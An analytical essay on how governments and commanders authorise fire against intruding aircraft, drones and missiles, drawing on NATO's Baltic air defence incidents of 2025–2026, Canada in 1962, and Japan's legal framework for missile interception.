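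The commander of the Italian unit, Colonel Gaetano Farina, said that the jets had appeared to be heading towards Tallinn, the capital. But Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that they had not been flying towards it and that he saw no acute threat, Naval Technology reported. The Czech president, Petr Pavel, had suggested over the weekend that NATO should respond militarily, and Pevkur answered that any response had to be proportionate.

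Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo, the commander of Estonia's forces, went further and said that shooting the jets down would have been a "strategic mistake" that many allies "probably would not have understood", according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. His remark suggests that allies can influence a decision without being consulted. An officer who knows their views and depends on their aircraft has a reason to hold fire.

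Estonia requested consultations under Article 4 on the day of the incursion, a Friday. NATO's spokesperson said that members would meet early the following week, as ERR News' *Estonia requests NATO Article 4 discussions following Russian airspace violations* (2025) reported, and the Council met on the Tuesday. The matter was no longer urgent once the MiGs had left, and the delay had little to do with the jets' speed. The ambassadors meet most weeks anyway, according to CP24's *Explaining NATO's Article 4 after Estonia sought consultations over Russian airspace violation* (2025), and nine days before the incursion they had gathered within hours to discuss the drones over Poland.

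At the meeting, SACEUR briefed the ambassadors, who condemned Russia and promised to strengthen air defence. Italy then agreed to keep an air defence battery in Estonia until the following spring. Consultation about the consequences of an incident can therefore change which defences an ally has for the next one.

Rutte and Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, reportedly quarrelled over whether to invoke Article 4. Rutte reportedly argued that using it too often would weaken the alliance, while Estonian officials insisted that their airspace mattered as much as Poland's. One source said that Rutte raised his voice, according to RBC-Ukraine (2025). Several outlets carried the story, which rests on anonymous sources. In public, Rutte called both the Polish and the Estonian requests warranted. There was plenty of time to hold a formal meeting, so if the account is accurate, the two men were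 arguing about how one would look.

### Ottawa in October 1962

Canada faced a similar problem during the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1957 it had placed its air defences under a joint command with the United States, NORAD, which the two governments formalised in an exchange of notes in May 1958. The notes called for "the fullest possible consultation" on the defence of North America. Canadian officials already doubted that this would always be possible. In January 1957 Arnold Heeney, Canada's ambassador in Washington, had drafted a letter conceding that an attack might seem only hours away, and that in such a case "time does not permit consultation" before an alert. Gladman and Archambault (2010) quote both documents in *Confronting the 'Essence of Decision'*.

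President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He debated his response in secret for almost a week, then announced a naval blockade on television on 22 October. He had informed Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, only shortly before the announcement. The United States asked Canada to bring its forces to the equivalent of DEFCON 3, an American alert level at which air forces are ready to deploy in 15 minutes. Diefenbaker resented the lack of consultation and feared provoking the Soviet Union, and his Cabinet debated the request for two days.

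Historians disagree about how far the forces acted before the Cabinet did. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the defence minister, Douglas Harkness, asked units to go to the Ready State, Canada's equivalent of DEFCON 3, while formal permission was still pending. Valour Canada's *Cuban Missile Crisis* says he raised the alert in defiance of Diefenbaker.

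Gladman and Archambault describe more hesitation. When Harkness told the chairman of the chiefs of staff, Air Chief Marshal Frank Miller, to put the forces on alert, Miller doubted that the minister had the authority. The two men took the question to Diefenbaker, and the chiefs of staff did not act on their own despite repeated requests from NORAD's commander. The accounts can be reconciled if Harkness had units prepare informally while the official alert was delayed.

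It is clearer that Canadian ships and aircraft had been hunting Soviet submarines alongside the Americans since early October. Their commanders acted under long-standing agreements between the two countries and needed no new Cabinet decision. More ships took on fuel and supplies after Kennedy's speech, but sailed only on 25 October, when they had formal authority. The Cabinet had approved the Ready State for Canada's NORAD forces on 24 October.

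The chiefs of staff may not have needed that approval. A December 1959 amendment to the defence department's War Book, its emergency manual, let them order the Ready State themselves and inform the minister. They seem to have forgotten this delegated authority, and Gladman and Archambault suggest that a long dispute over a newer edition was the reason. On 25 October ministers approved the new edition in principle and made the Ready State subject to the prime minister's consent, which took back some of the authority granted in 1959.

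Gladman and Archambault argue that the speed of the crisis, the need for secrecy and Diefenbaker's hostility to Washington made prior consultation impossible. The dates undermine the claim about speed, because Kennedy had six days to call Ottawa, far more than the few hours that worried Heeney. He chose secrecy, perhaps for good reasons, and then expected Canada to respond at once, so the emergency Canada faced on 22 October came partly from the American timetable.

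### Consent given earlier

Critics of fast air defence argue that governments still consult, but only after officers have acted and there is nothing left to decide. The Council's meeting of 5 March 2026 seems to fit this criticism. The ambassadors met "for an update", according to NATO's record. They thanked SACEUR for his quick response and backed a readiness level that was already in force. A government with doubts would have found it hard to oppose a measure that seemed to have just protected an ally.

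Defenders of the system reply that governments gave their consent earlier, when they approved the plans and the rules. The 1958 NORAD agreement made it an explicit principle that national authorities would approve its wartime plans "in peacetime", so that commanders could carry them out rapidly in an emergency, according to the text published by the Government of Canada. The rules for engaging hostile aircraft over Canada had to be Canada's own or approved by both governments, according to NORAD's history of late 1959. After the incursion of September 2025, Michal said that Estonia had specific parameters for shooting down intruding jets. Rutte said that SACEUR's authority passed down to commanders on the ground, who could "take the ultimate decision" if necessary.

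This is a good answer to the claim that nobody consulted. A government that has agreed to the conditions for firing has taken part in the decision, much as a legislature takes part in an arrest by passing the criminal law. But prior consent loses value if the people who must act on it do not know about it, as in Ottawa, or if circumstances have changed since governments gave it.

NATO's standing plan for air and missile defence was old by March 2026. Grynkewich told the Senate that the alliance was rewriting it for the first time in decades and should finish by the summer, according to DefenseScoop's *NATO rewriting integrated air defense plans for the first time in decades* (2026). Finland and Sweden, which joined in 2023 and 2024, had therefore inherited much of a plan written by other governments. NATO may have updated its rules of engagement separately, so the plan's age does not prove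 the allies' consent was out of date. The rewrite gave allies an opportunity to consult about the rules, as did the debate that June about giving SACEUR more freedom to shoot down drones.

Agreeing to shoot down Iranian missiles is also different from agreeing to a war with Iran. Türkiye spent the weeks before the war trying to mediate between Washington and Tehran, so allies had time to discuss whether to attack. A missile's flight time cannot justify a failure to consult at that stage, just as it could not have justified Kennedy's silence in 1962.

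Prior consent can also be hard to withdraw. The readiness level that the Council backed on 5 March had no fixed end date and was to last until the threat subsided. NATO's statement that day left SACEUR to adjust the alliance's forces "whenever needed". Because the alliance decides by consensus, one government can refuse to grant an open-ended authority, but all of them would presumably have to agree to end it. A dissenting government could still withdraw its own ships, batteries or aircraft, but this would have little effect on the system if the interceptors belonged to another ally.

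## Who may open fire in NATO

A government that consents in advance gives up more or less control depending on how it words the rule. Authority is pre-delegated if an officer or crew can fire, once the stated conditions are met, without a politician approving the particular shot.

Armed forces generally let aircrew fire without special authorisation in self-defence, for example at an aircraft that is attacking them. NATO's rules treat force as a last resort except in self-defence, according to Martisiute's *Russia's aerial incursions in the Baltic* (2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre in Brussels. This exception would not cover a pilot who fires at a drone he is following across farmland towards a refinery, because the drone poses no danger to him.

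A minister may also hand over the decision during an incident. She might, for example, tell an air force general to use his judgement about a drone. The general then holds engagement authority, but the minister knows about that drone and could have refused. Under pre-delegation, the incident could be over before she hears of it.

Pre-delegation and automation can each exist without the other. For example, a government would have automation without pre-delegation if it kept an automatic gun switched off until ministers learned of incoming drones and approved its use against them.

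### The parts of a rule

A rule that pre-delegates authority has to settle who may order the shot, against what, where, on what evidence, for how long, and who can withdraw the permission. NATO keeps its own rules secret, so the following one is invented:

> *This example is invented.* From 1 October to 31 January, the duty commander of the air operations centre may order allied fighters to destroy a drone over State A if two radars have tracked it across the border, a pilot has visually confirmed that it carries no crew, and its wreckage would probably fall at least 1 km from any inhabited building. The defence minister of State A, or of the state that owns the fighter, may withdraw this authority at any time by informing the centre.

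Governments could loosen each part separately.

| Part | Invented rule | Looser version |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The duty commander | Any pilot on the mission |
| Against what | Drones | Any aircraft |
| Where | Over State A, away from inhabited buildings | Anywhere over State A |
| On what evidence | Two radar tracks and a pilot's sighting | One radar track |
| For how long | Four months | Until further notice |
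| Who can revoke it | Either of two ministers | All NATO members, by consensus |

The other rows can matter more than the first, which debates about pre-delegation tend to focus on. If a pilot must see the drone before firing, a cloudy night could prevent every shot, whoever holds the authority. In that case, dropping the condition would widen the rule far more than moving the decision from a commander to a pilot.

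The wording also determines how much judgement a government delegates. A commander can check whether there are two radar tracks, but has to estimate where wreckage will "probably" fall. A rule that allowed fire at anything "threatening" would leave the commander to decide the hardest question, which is what counts as a threat. Because the rule uses "may", the commander could still let the drone go even if every condition were met.

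Either minister could easily revoke the hypothetical rule between incidents. During an incident, a minister could revoke it only if she knew about the drone, and pre-delegation removes the need to tell her. A government that wants a real chance to stop a shot has to reserve a veto and also require that a minister be warned before anyone fires.

### From SACEUR to the cockpit

NATO's air and missile defence policy, which defence ministers endorsed in February 2025, describes a round-the-clock system to which members have permanently assigned their national authority to defend allies (NATO, 2025). The policy combines centralised control, in which senior headquarters set the direction and allocate forces, with decentralised execution, in which lower levels can respond flexibly. It also calls for the system to move quickly from peacetime to crisis and conflict, which would be hard if governments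 had to grant new authority at each stage.

SACEUR heads the military chain, followed by the air commander at Ramstein and then the combined air operations centres, which each direct aircraft over a large region. According to NATO, the responsible centre decides which base will launch jets when an aircraft or drone violates allied airspace. Estonian World's *Why NATO held fire on Russian jets* reports that the centre at Uedem, in western Germany, directed the jets that escorted the Russian MiGs out of Estonia in September 2025, working with Estonia's own command centre. Control and reporting centres closer to the scene monitor the radar picture and guide the pilots by radio.

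Political authority is more scattered. For a NATO mission such as the one over the Baltic states, the North Atlantic Council sets the rules of engagement unanimously and SACEUR carries them out, as Jozwiak (2025) explains in *As NATO Mulls Response To Trespassing Russian Warplanes*. But NATO owns few weapons, and the governments that lend it theirs can attach caveats. In Jozwiak's hypothetical case, commanders ask Italian jets to shoot down drones over Poland, and a military chief, the defence minister or the prime minister in Rome would have to approve, depending on the agreement. Other governments let SACEUR or his commanders decide.

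This can be reconciled with the 2025 policy's permanent assignment of authority if the policy gives NATO the task of defending the airspace while each government keeps some control over how NATO uses its aircraft. A single shot over Estonia may therefore depend on the Council's rules, a caveat from the government that owns the jet, and Estonia's wishes.

Governments can also act outside NATO's chain of command. In 2015, after repeated warnings, Türkiye shot down a Russian bomber that had been in its airspace for 17 seconds. Jozwiak calls this a simpler situation, since Türkiye used its own air force as it saw fit. NATO's rules still leave members free to do so, according to Martisiute. Poland has changed its national rules rather than wait for the alliance.

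Ballistic missile defence must rely even more on procedures agreed beforehand. Those procedures are secret too, and the interception of 4 March 2026 reveals little about them, because either pre-delegation by the Council or a quick decision by a national official could explain its speed.

### When the nearest jet has different rules

A caveat can alter any part of a rule. In Afghanistan some allies restricted where their troops could go and which weapons they could use, and others required their senior officer to get permission from home before joining a new operation. Over Europe, one government may let its pilots shoot down an object on radar evidence while another insists that they see it first, according to Tidey, in *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?*

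Each standard of evidence has a drawback. A pilot who must see the target is less likely to destroy something harmless, but may be unable to fire at night or in cloud. Radar works in both conditions but makes mistakes that a pilot would not. On 13 September 2026 the Lithuanian armed forces issued an air alert because radar had detected what looked like a drone. Lrytas' *Kaunas provided more information on the downed drone* (2026) reported that NATO jets went to look and found a flock of birds.

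Differences between caveats matter because the aircraft that responds is often the closest one. When a drone entered Estonia in May 2026, Portuguese jets were stationed in the country, but Romanian jets from Lithuania were nearer and shot it down. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said in Estonian World's *NATO jet shoots down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia* that "whoever is closest at that moment reacts." If Portugal and Romania had imposed different conditions, whether anyone fired could have depended on which country's jets happened to be closer.

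In October 2025, a month after the incursions into Poland and Estonia, most allies called for fewer caveats in northern and eastern Europe. Rutte said that caveats "are holding us back". The American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, complained that caveats on fighter jets made it harder for SACEUR to respond immediately. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, wanted a single set of rules. His Swedish counterpart, Pål Jonson, offered Sweden as a model because it leaves the decision to fire to the pilot or the ship's commander.

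NATO officials slightly weakened the campaign's case by saying that caveats had caused no trouble in September, when allied jets shot down several drones over Poland. Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, agreed that SACEUR already had broad authority. She told the Carnegie Endowment that this authority came from defence plans NATO activated on the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But she added that not every ally interprets the rules of engagement as broadly as Poland does. According to Martisiute, Spain had declined to authorise its fighters in Lithuania to strike Russian aircraft.

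NATO leaders had tried to reduce caveats before, at a summit in Riga in 2006, and achieved little. Rafael Loss of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Tidey that the chances were better this time because the threat was closer. But he called an end to caveats "far-fetched". Governments keep caveats, he said, because the decision concerns whether their citizens kill or die in NATO's name.

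### From air policing to air defence

The Baltic states have no fighter jets, so since 2004 their allies have taken turns sending them for a mission called Baltic Air Policing. For 22 years those jets identified and escorted intruders without firing. The Estonian research centre ICDS (2025) described Baltic Air Policing as a peacetime mission in which pilots could use lethal force only when everything else had failed.

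Lithuania's governments grew impatient with these limits. In September 2024, then defence minister Laurynas Kasčiūnas wanted NATO to speed up the steps between a radar detection and the launch of jets, but said that allies should decide on a shootdown collectively, according to United24 Media's *Lithuania urges NATO to strengthen air patrols after Russian drone crash*. A year later his successor, Dovilė Šakalienė, asked SACEUR to replace air policing with an air defence mission, LRT's *Lithuania’s MoD calls for replacing NATO’s air policing with ‘defence mission’* (2025) reported. The president's security adviser, Deividas Matulionis, said in LRT's *Lithuania expects expanded powers for NATO air mission amid Russian threats* (2025) that the same jets would be able to use force against hostile aircraft that posed a threat, as well as escort them.

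Those requests followed Russian incursions, but by the time NATO granted them, stray Ukrainian drones had also become a problem for the Baltic governments. Ukraine was sending long-range drones at Russian ports and refineries near the Baltic Sea, and some entered allied airspace, often after Russian jamming. One hit the chimney of an Estonian power station in March 2026. On 7 May another crashed near an oil depot at Rēzekne in Latvia. Nobody had fired at it, and this led to the fall of the Latvian government. The prime minister, Evika Siliņa, forced her defence minister to resign and her coalition collapsed, according to Euromaidan Press' *French NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia in country’s first intercept* (2026).

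At the Ankara summit on 7 and 8 July 2026, NATO's members agreed to turn air policing into air defence. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Pevkur at meeting with Portuguese Defence Minister Melo* (2026) says that the new mission starts on 1 August and can draw on NATO's whole air and missile defence system, whereas the old one mainly watched the airspace and responded to violations. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna in Ankara* (2026) adds that the change is part of an update to NATO's air and missile defence plan, which SACEUR had told the US Senate was being rewritten. The ministry says the new mission makes "active defensive operations" possible. Sytas reported that Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, said pilots would have a wider mandate, including destroying "objects that pose a threat".

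Großwald's defence newsletter piece *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* makes the stronger claim that engagement authority moved from national capitals to SACEUR, who delegates it through Uedem to the cockpit. The piece lists several news organisations as sources but does not attribute this claim to any one of them. It also quotes Pevkur as saying that once commanders have identified a threat and ruled out danger to people below, "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button". Großwald notes that national caveats could still apply even then.

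The two Estonian ministries do not mention a transfer of authority to SACEUR. *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission*, by the Estonian Defence Forces, does not mention one either and describes the change as a greater capability for active defence. They may have left it out because the rules are secret, so the omission does not refute Großwald.

There is better evidence that the newsletter overstates how much authority capitals had before. The Council already set the mission's rules, and the 2025 policy had assigned national authority to NATO. On 19 May, ten weeks before the new mission began, Lithuania's defence minister said that allied jets would shoot down any threatening drone over his country (The Baltic Times, *Lithuania says allied jets would shoot down threatening drones in its airspace*, 2026). By then, allied jets had fired over Estonia, and they fired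 over Latvia in June.

The most plausible reading is that governments gave NATO commanders clearer standing permission to fire, relaxed some of the conditions, and let them use ground-based weapons as well as jets. That would be a real change, but a smaller one than transferring the authority to fire from 32 governments to one general.

Whatever its exact terms, the new mandate followed ten months of discussion between Šakalienė's request and the summit, and any of the governments involved could have blocked it.

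### Who decided over the Baltic states

Allied jets shot down four drones over the three countries between May and September 2026, two before the new mission began and two after. In November they tried and failed to destroy a fifth.

| Date and country | Jets | Reported time | Who decided, according to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May, Estonia | Romanian F-16s | About 14 minutes from entry to shot | "We", said Estonia's minister |
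| 8 June, Latvia | French Rafales | 47 minutes from public alert to shot | NATO command, said Latvia's minister |
| 14 August, Latvia | Italian Eurofighters | Not given | Not stated |
| 15 September, Lithuania | Italian Eurofighters | About 30 minutes in the country | Not stated |
| 11 November, Lithuania | NATO jets | Two failed attempts | Not stated |

Even in the best-documented case, the one over Estonia, accounts conflict on why the jets were in the air. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) states that two Romanian F-16s were on a routine training flight when the drone arrived around noon, and that one of them fired a single missile at 12:14. According to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *A first for the “Carpathian Vipers” Detachment* (2026), Uedem launched the jets on alert at about 11:00. Lithuania's defence minister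 also said that they had launched on alert.

Romania and Estonia are in the same time zone, so by the Romanian account the jets took off about an hour before the drone entered Estonia. Perhaps Uedem launched them for an earlier alert elsewhere in the region, or perhaps it redirected a training flight and the Romanian ministry called this a scramble. Either way, the jets were already in the air when the drone crossed the border, which helps explain how they could shoot it down a quarter of an hour later.

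The accounts also differ on who made the decision. Pevkur told AP (2026) that "we decided that we need to take it down", which could mean the Estonian government, Estonian officers or the allies together. The Romanian ministry says its pilots completed the procedures for identification, engagement approval and limiting risk, so they did not act on their own authority. The Estonian military says a Latvian control centre led the operation. Counting the German site of the Uedem centre, at least four countries were involved in the shot, and none of the statements identifies who approved it.

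Pevkur's words do not prove that he was asked to approve the shot, because ministers often say "we" about things their armed forces have done. The shot was a political decision made during an incident if he approved it, and pre-delegation if he only learned of it while officers applied what he called agreed procedures.

The evidence for pre-delegation is stronger in the Latvian case of 8 June. Großwald reports that Latvia's defence minister said NATO command decided to shoot down the drone. According to The Insider, he also said the decision came only after authorities had confirmed that a shootdown would not endanger people or civilian infrastructure. Those authorities may well have been Latvian, in which case Latvia had a practical say even though a NATO officer gave the order.

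The Latvian military issued its first alert at 9:18 and raised the level at about 9:40, according to LRT's *Lithuania-based French NATO fighter jets shoot down a drone over Latvia* (2026). Newswav's *NATO jets shoot down drone in Latvian airspace* reports that the French Rafales destroyed the drone at 10:05. That would have left plenty of time to telephone ministers in both Riga and Paris, though no account mentions such a call.

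Two weeks after the mission changed its name, an Italian Eurofighter shot down another drone over Latvia. Connor (2026) reported in *NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia* that two Turkish F-16s also took off under NATO command. The governments did not say whether the new mandate had made any difference, and from the outside the engagement looked much like the one in June.

Italian jets fired again on 15 September, soon after midnight, at a drone that had entered Lithuania from Belarus about half an hour earlier. According to Daily Baltic's *NATO fighters destroy drone over Kaišiadorys district* (2026), the military did not think a strike was imminent, and the jets destroyed it over remote countryside. Lithuania's defence minister said that radar data and other technical indicators had identified it as a drone that had to be "neutralised", but he did not mention a pilot seeing it.

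This differs from the May case, in which a pilot identified the drone by sight. The head of Estonia's air force, Brigadier General Riivo Valge, said that visual identification was required in peacetime and that good weather had helped. NATO may have relaxed that requirement in August, or Italy's caveat may have differed from Romania's. The Italian pilots may also have seen the drone, for example with a night sensor, and the minister may have left this out.

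On 11 November jets followed a drone that flew from Belarus into Lithuania, briefly crossed into Poland and then turned north. They identified it near Kaunas but held fire because it was above an urban area. They later tried twice to shoot it down. A missile missed, and its remains came down in the northern district of Biržai, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). The drone went on into Latvia.

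Lithuania's chief of defence staff, Rear Admiral Giedrius Premeneckas, explained the failure by citing the city and the two unsuccessful attempts. The head of the crisis management centre, Vilmantas Vitkauskas, suggested that bad weather or an unsafe area below might have prevented a shootdown, according to Daily Baltic's *Missile fired at drone falls in Biržai district* (2026). Nobody blamed a lack of permission or a slow answer from a capital. More than three months into the new mission, the jets apparently had the authority they needed but failed to shoot down the drone because of where it flew and how hard it was to hit.

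### The dispute over wider authority

Martisiute wants NATO to announce that it will shoot down intruders. She argues that Russia has no reason to stop its incursions if it faces no consequences for them. This deterrence argument applies much better to Russian aircraft than to the drones that allied jets have destroyed, most of which officials attributed to Ukrainian attacks on Russia or to Russian jamming. A threat cannot deter a stray drone, and Russia loses nothing when NATO destroys a Ukrainian weapon. The better reason to shoot such drones down is that they may carry explosives and may crash into a house or an oil depot.

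Deciding whether to shoot down a crewed Russian aircraft is harder than deciding whether to shoot down a drone. The threat of a shootdown might influence the officers who plan the aircraft's routes, but carrying it out could kill a pilot and lead Russia to fire back. Officials told Jozwiak that permission to fire at a drone is much easier to get. Rutte rejected calls to shoot down every Russian plane that enters allied airspace and said jets should guide out those that pose no threat. Nausėda's phrase about objects that pose a threat does not distinguish between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, so outsiders cannot tell how far the Baltic mandate extends to Russian pilots.

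Speed can matter even against drones that spend half an hour or more over allied territory, because a crew may be able to fire safely for only a small part of that time. A drone at 180 km/h covers 3 km a minute, so a 9 km stretch of empty land between two towns gives the crew three minutes. If the pilot has to wait while an official in another capital finds the right minister, the drone may reach the next town first. Pre-delegation lets the pilot fire without that wait. A government could get much of the same benefit by deciding while the drone was still approaching and leaving only the moment of firing to the crew.

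Supporters of a single standard can argue that permission to fire should not depend on which country's jet happens to be nearest. But all 32 governments would have to agree on the standard. Consensus gives the most cautious government the most leverage, so the common rules might be tighter than those Sweden or Poland already uses. Commanders would gain consistency, but some of the pilots who are now freest to fire could lose that freedom.

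Both sides also cite Russian probing. ICDS argued in 2025 that Russia knew force was the mission's last resort and was exploiting this to make its incursions gradually bolder. Wider authority to fire would remove that opportunity, but Russia could then send cheap drones to find out which objects draw fire, how quickly and from which base. Martisiute acknowledges that some allies fear an "escalation trap", in which Russia provokes a shootdown to escalate the conflict.

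NATO keeps its rules secret partly to keep adversaries from learning when its forces will fire, but officials reveal parts of them whenever they explain an incident publicly. Anyone who read the Lithuanian reports in November learned that jets will hold fire over a city. Changing the rules would not remove this weakness unless governments accepted the risk of wreckage falling on their own citizens.

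The objection about national control is strongest for the government that owns the jet. According to Großwald, the alliance's military command now bears the risk of a mistaken shot. Martisiute says that responsibility for lethal force lies with the national authority whose aircraft fires, and asks how united the allies would be if Russia retaliated against that state alone. Her account seems more realistic, because after a deadly mistake journalists, prosecutors and Moscow would want to know which air force had fired.

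Defenders of the new mandate can answer that these governments volunteered, agreed to the rules in the Council and can still attach caveats. The jets also rotate every four months, so no government has to lend its aircraft indefinitely, and the next contributor can negotiate its conditions before its jets arrive.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have less freedom of that kind. They asked for the wider mandate, but they have no fighters of their own to send if they come to dislike how allied pilots use it. They do control some weapons themselves. When a drone crossed Latvia's eastern border on 27 November, the Latvian military launched an interceptor drone while NATO jets took off (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*). The interceptor returned to its launch site, and the military did not say where the intruding drone had come from or whether it was destroyed.

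## Who may open fire in Japan and South Korea

Unlike the Baltic states, Japan and South Korea have substantial air and missile defences of their own. Japan has Patriot batteries across the country and eight destroyers that can intercept ballistic missiles, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Integrated Air and Missile Defense*. South Korea has Patriots and a home-built interceptor, the Cheongung-II. The two countries share warnings, but each decides for itself when to fire.

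Japan's rules are easier to study than NATO's secret ones. A published statute sets the conditions for firing, and the defence ministry has released the terms of some orders.

### Japan's two kinds of order

Japan's constitution renounces the use of force in international disputes, so its military, the Self-Defense Forces, needs a legal basis for each kind of operation. In 2005 the Diet, Japan's parliament, gave it the power to destroy incoming missiles, now in Article 82-3 of the Self-Defense Forces Act. Article 82-3 covers missiles that arrive before the government has recognised an armed attack on Japan, as well as accidents such as a failed satellite launch. Once the government has recognised an attack, the forces fight under a broader power called a defence operation, according to the defence ministry's 2024 white paper.

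The defence minister can issue an order against a particular threat if a missile may come towards Japan and cause damage there. The prime minister must approve the order, and the defence minister must lift it once the danger has passed.

The article also allows pre-delegation through an advance order, for a missile that might arrive too suddenly for the prime minister to approve its interception. The minister writes emergency procedures, the prime minister approves them, and the minister then orders units to follow them for a set period. An order against a particular threat also normally precedes the launch, so under either kind of order a crew can fire without consulting a politician about the missile in flight. The prime minister must promptly report any interception to the Diet.

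In May 2023 North Korea announced a satellite launch, and Japan's defence minister issued an advance order. He probably chose this kind of order because a launch that went to plan would not endanger Japan. According to a summary published by Japan's Ministry of Defense, an air force general, the head of Air Defense Command, was to direct destroyers in the East China Sea and Patriot batteries on Okinawa and three smaller islands. They could fire over Japan or the surrounding high seas until 11 June, but only at an object that appeared to have been launched from North Korea and that Japan's own missile defence system had confirmed would fall on Japanese territory.

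Under that condition, Japanese crews could use an allied warning to decide where to look, but could not fire based on the warning alone. A missile that merely passed over Japan, as North Korean missiles did in 2017 and 2022, would not meet the condition either.

That June, a ministry official used looser wording in an email to Voice of America's Korean service, saying that Japan would respond if there was a "possibility" of a missile landing on its territory. The difference could matter early in a missile's flight, when the predicted impact area may include both sea and coast. A crew that waits for confirmation may lose much of the short time it has to intercept.

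### From temporary to standing orders

Japan first used this power in March 2009, shortly before North Korea launched what it called a communications satellite. The orders were temporary for some years afterwards. In April 2013 the minister issued one after signs of a launch, but no launch followed. The government lifted the order before it expired and never officially made it public, according to Japan Today's *Gov't lifts order for SDF to shoot down N Korean missiles*.

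Mobile launchers made this practice harder to sustain, because Japan could no longer count on seeing preparations in time. In August 2016, The Japan News' *Japan to make missile interception a standing order* (2016) reported that the government planned to keep an interception order permanently in effect. The order issued that month was to last at least three months before the government reviewed it, according to Reuters' *Japan orders military to be ready for N.Korea missile launch* (2016). Asia News Network reported that in June 2023 the minister extended the May order indefinitely, because North Korea seemed increasingly likely to launch after the period it had announced.

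A standing order has a clear advantage over a hurried request for approval, and ministers can revoke it at any time. But Article 82-3 requires the minister to set a period for an advance order, presumably so that politicians reconsider it from time to time. Routine renewals weaken that check, and an indefinite extension nearly removes it.

Japan's government can have an order to intercept missiles in force without announcing it, as it did in 2013, so outsiders cannot tell from its silence in 2026 whether crews currently have permission to fire. The chain of command is public, however. Since Japan created a Joint Operations Command in March 2025, the head of that command, rather than the air force general, has been responsible for directing any interceptions. Japan is not known to have fired at a North Korean missile under such an order.

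### Using force for an ally

Article 82-3 protects only Japan. For decades, Japanese governments also held that the constitution forbade collective self-defence, meaning the use of force to defend another state under attack. An advisory panel's report, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2014), listed four cases in which this interpretation could prevent an effective response. One was a ballistic missile that might be heading for the United States.

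In July 2014 the Cabinet reinterpreted the constitution to permit limited collective self-defence, as the defence ministry's research institute, NIDS (2016), recounts. The security laws of 2015 put this into effect. Japan may now use force for another country if three conditions are met:

1. An armed attack on a country with close ties to Japan has occurred. It threatens Japan's survival and creates a clear danger that the Japanese people's rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness will be fundamentally overturned.
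2. Japan has no other appropriate way to repel the attack.
3. Japan uses only the minimum force necessary.

The legal term for the first condition is a "survival-threatening situation". The Cabinet decides whether one exists and adopts a basic response plan, which it must submit to the Diet for approval. The Diet must also approve an order to fight, normally before it is given, but in an emergency it can do so afterwards.

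A narrower power, in Article 95-2 of the Self-Defense Forces Act, also lets Japanese personnel use weapons to protect the ships, aircraft and other equipment of foreign forces working with them in activities that contribute to Japan's defence. The foreign force has to ask for protection, and the defence minister has to agree. Personnel on the spot then judge whether to fire. The power does not apply where combat is already under way.

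Japan carried out 11 such missions in 2025. In four of them, it protected American warships that were gathering information on ballistic missiles and other risks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Conducted Foreign Weapons Protection 11 Times in 2025* (2026). In two others, it protected British warships during joint training, the first time it had protected British forces.

The government distinguishes this "use of weapons" from the "use of force" that the constitution restricts. In 2016 the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which advises the government on law, said that Japanese forces could defend their own equipment without using force in the constitutional sense, even against another state. The 2015 laws applied the same reasoning to allied equipment. The Japan Innovation Party, then in opposition, objected that year that protecting allied equipment would be the beginning of de facto collective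 self-defence. The objection is strong when a destroyer shoots down a missile aimed at an American ship, because the attacker would have little reason to care about the legal basis in Japanese law.

### A missile bound for Guam

In August 2017 North Korea threatened to fire four missiles over western Japan into the sea 30 to 40 km from Guam, a US territory with large American bases. Japan's defence minister, Itsunori Onodera, told parliament that Japan could use its Aegis destroyers against such missiles. He argued that an attack on Guam would weaken the American deterrent that protects Japan, and so could threaten Japan's existence.

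AP reported that this reversed Japan's earlier position, while Reuters' *Japan 'could legally intercept North Korean rocket headed for Guam'* called it a restatement of government policy. Both can be right, since the reversal had already come with the 2014 reinterpretation and the 2015 laws.

Only one of Japan's powers clearly fits the case:

| Legal basis | Who decides | Could Japan fire at a missile bound for Guam? |
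|---|---|---|
| Article 82-3 | Minister and prime minister, in advance | Only if the missile went off course towards Japan |
| Protection of allied equipment | Minister approves the mission, personnel decide to fire | No, a distant island is not equipment working with Japanese forces |
| Armed attack on Japan | Cabinet and Diet | Perhaps, if the missile was part of an attack that included Japan |
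| Survival-threatening situation | Cabinet and Diet | Yes, if all three conditions were met |

There would be very little time to apply the last of these. By a rough calculation, a missile on the most efficient path to Guam would cross western Japan about five and a half minutes after launch, at a height of more than 500 km. After the 300 seconds deducted in the earlier time budget, about half a minute would remain to decide whether to intercept it there. A destroyer farther out in the Pacific could intercept the missile later, which would give its crew perhaps two more minutes to decide.

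A missile bound for Hawaii would cross northern Japan, somewhat higher and about 40 per cent faster than one bound for Guam. In 2017 experts doubted that Japan could hit even a missile bound for Guam. Japan has since acquired the SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor with a longer reach. The destroyer *Maya* tested it successfully in November 2022, and in 2020 an American destroyer used the same type to destroy a test target of intercontinental range. An interception is therefore more plausible than it was in 2017, if a ship is in the right place.

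No Cabinet could properly weigh the three conditions in half a minute, but it could do so during a crisis that had already lasted for days, and then let commanders decide on individual shots. The legal definitions make this harder when defending an ally than when defending Japan. According to Japan's Ministry of Defense, the government can recognise an armed attack on Japan while the attack is still imminent, but it can recognise a survival-threatening situation only once the attack on the ally has occurred.

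Japanese governments have long said that an attack occurs once the attacker begins to carry it out, so Japan would not have to wait for Guam to be hit. But the Cabinet could hardly act in time to authorise fire at the first missile of a surprise attack. The law is much more useful against later missiles, once the Cabinet has recognised the situation and ordered the forces to act.

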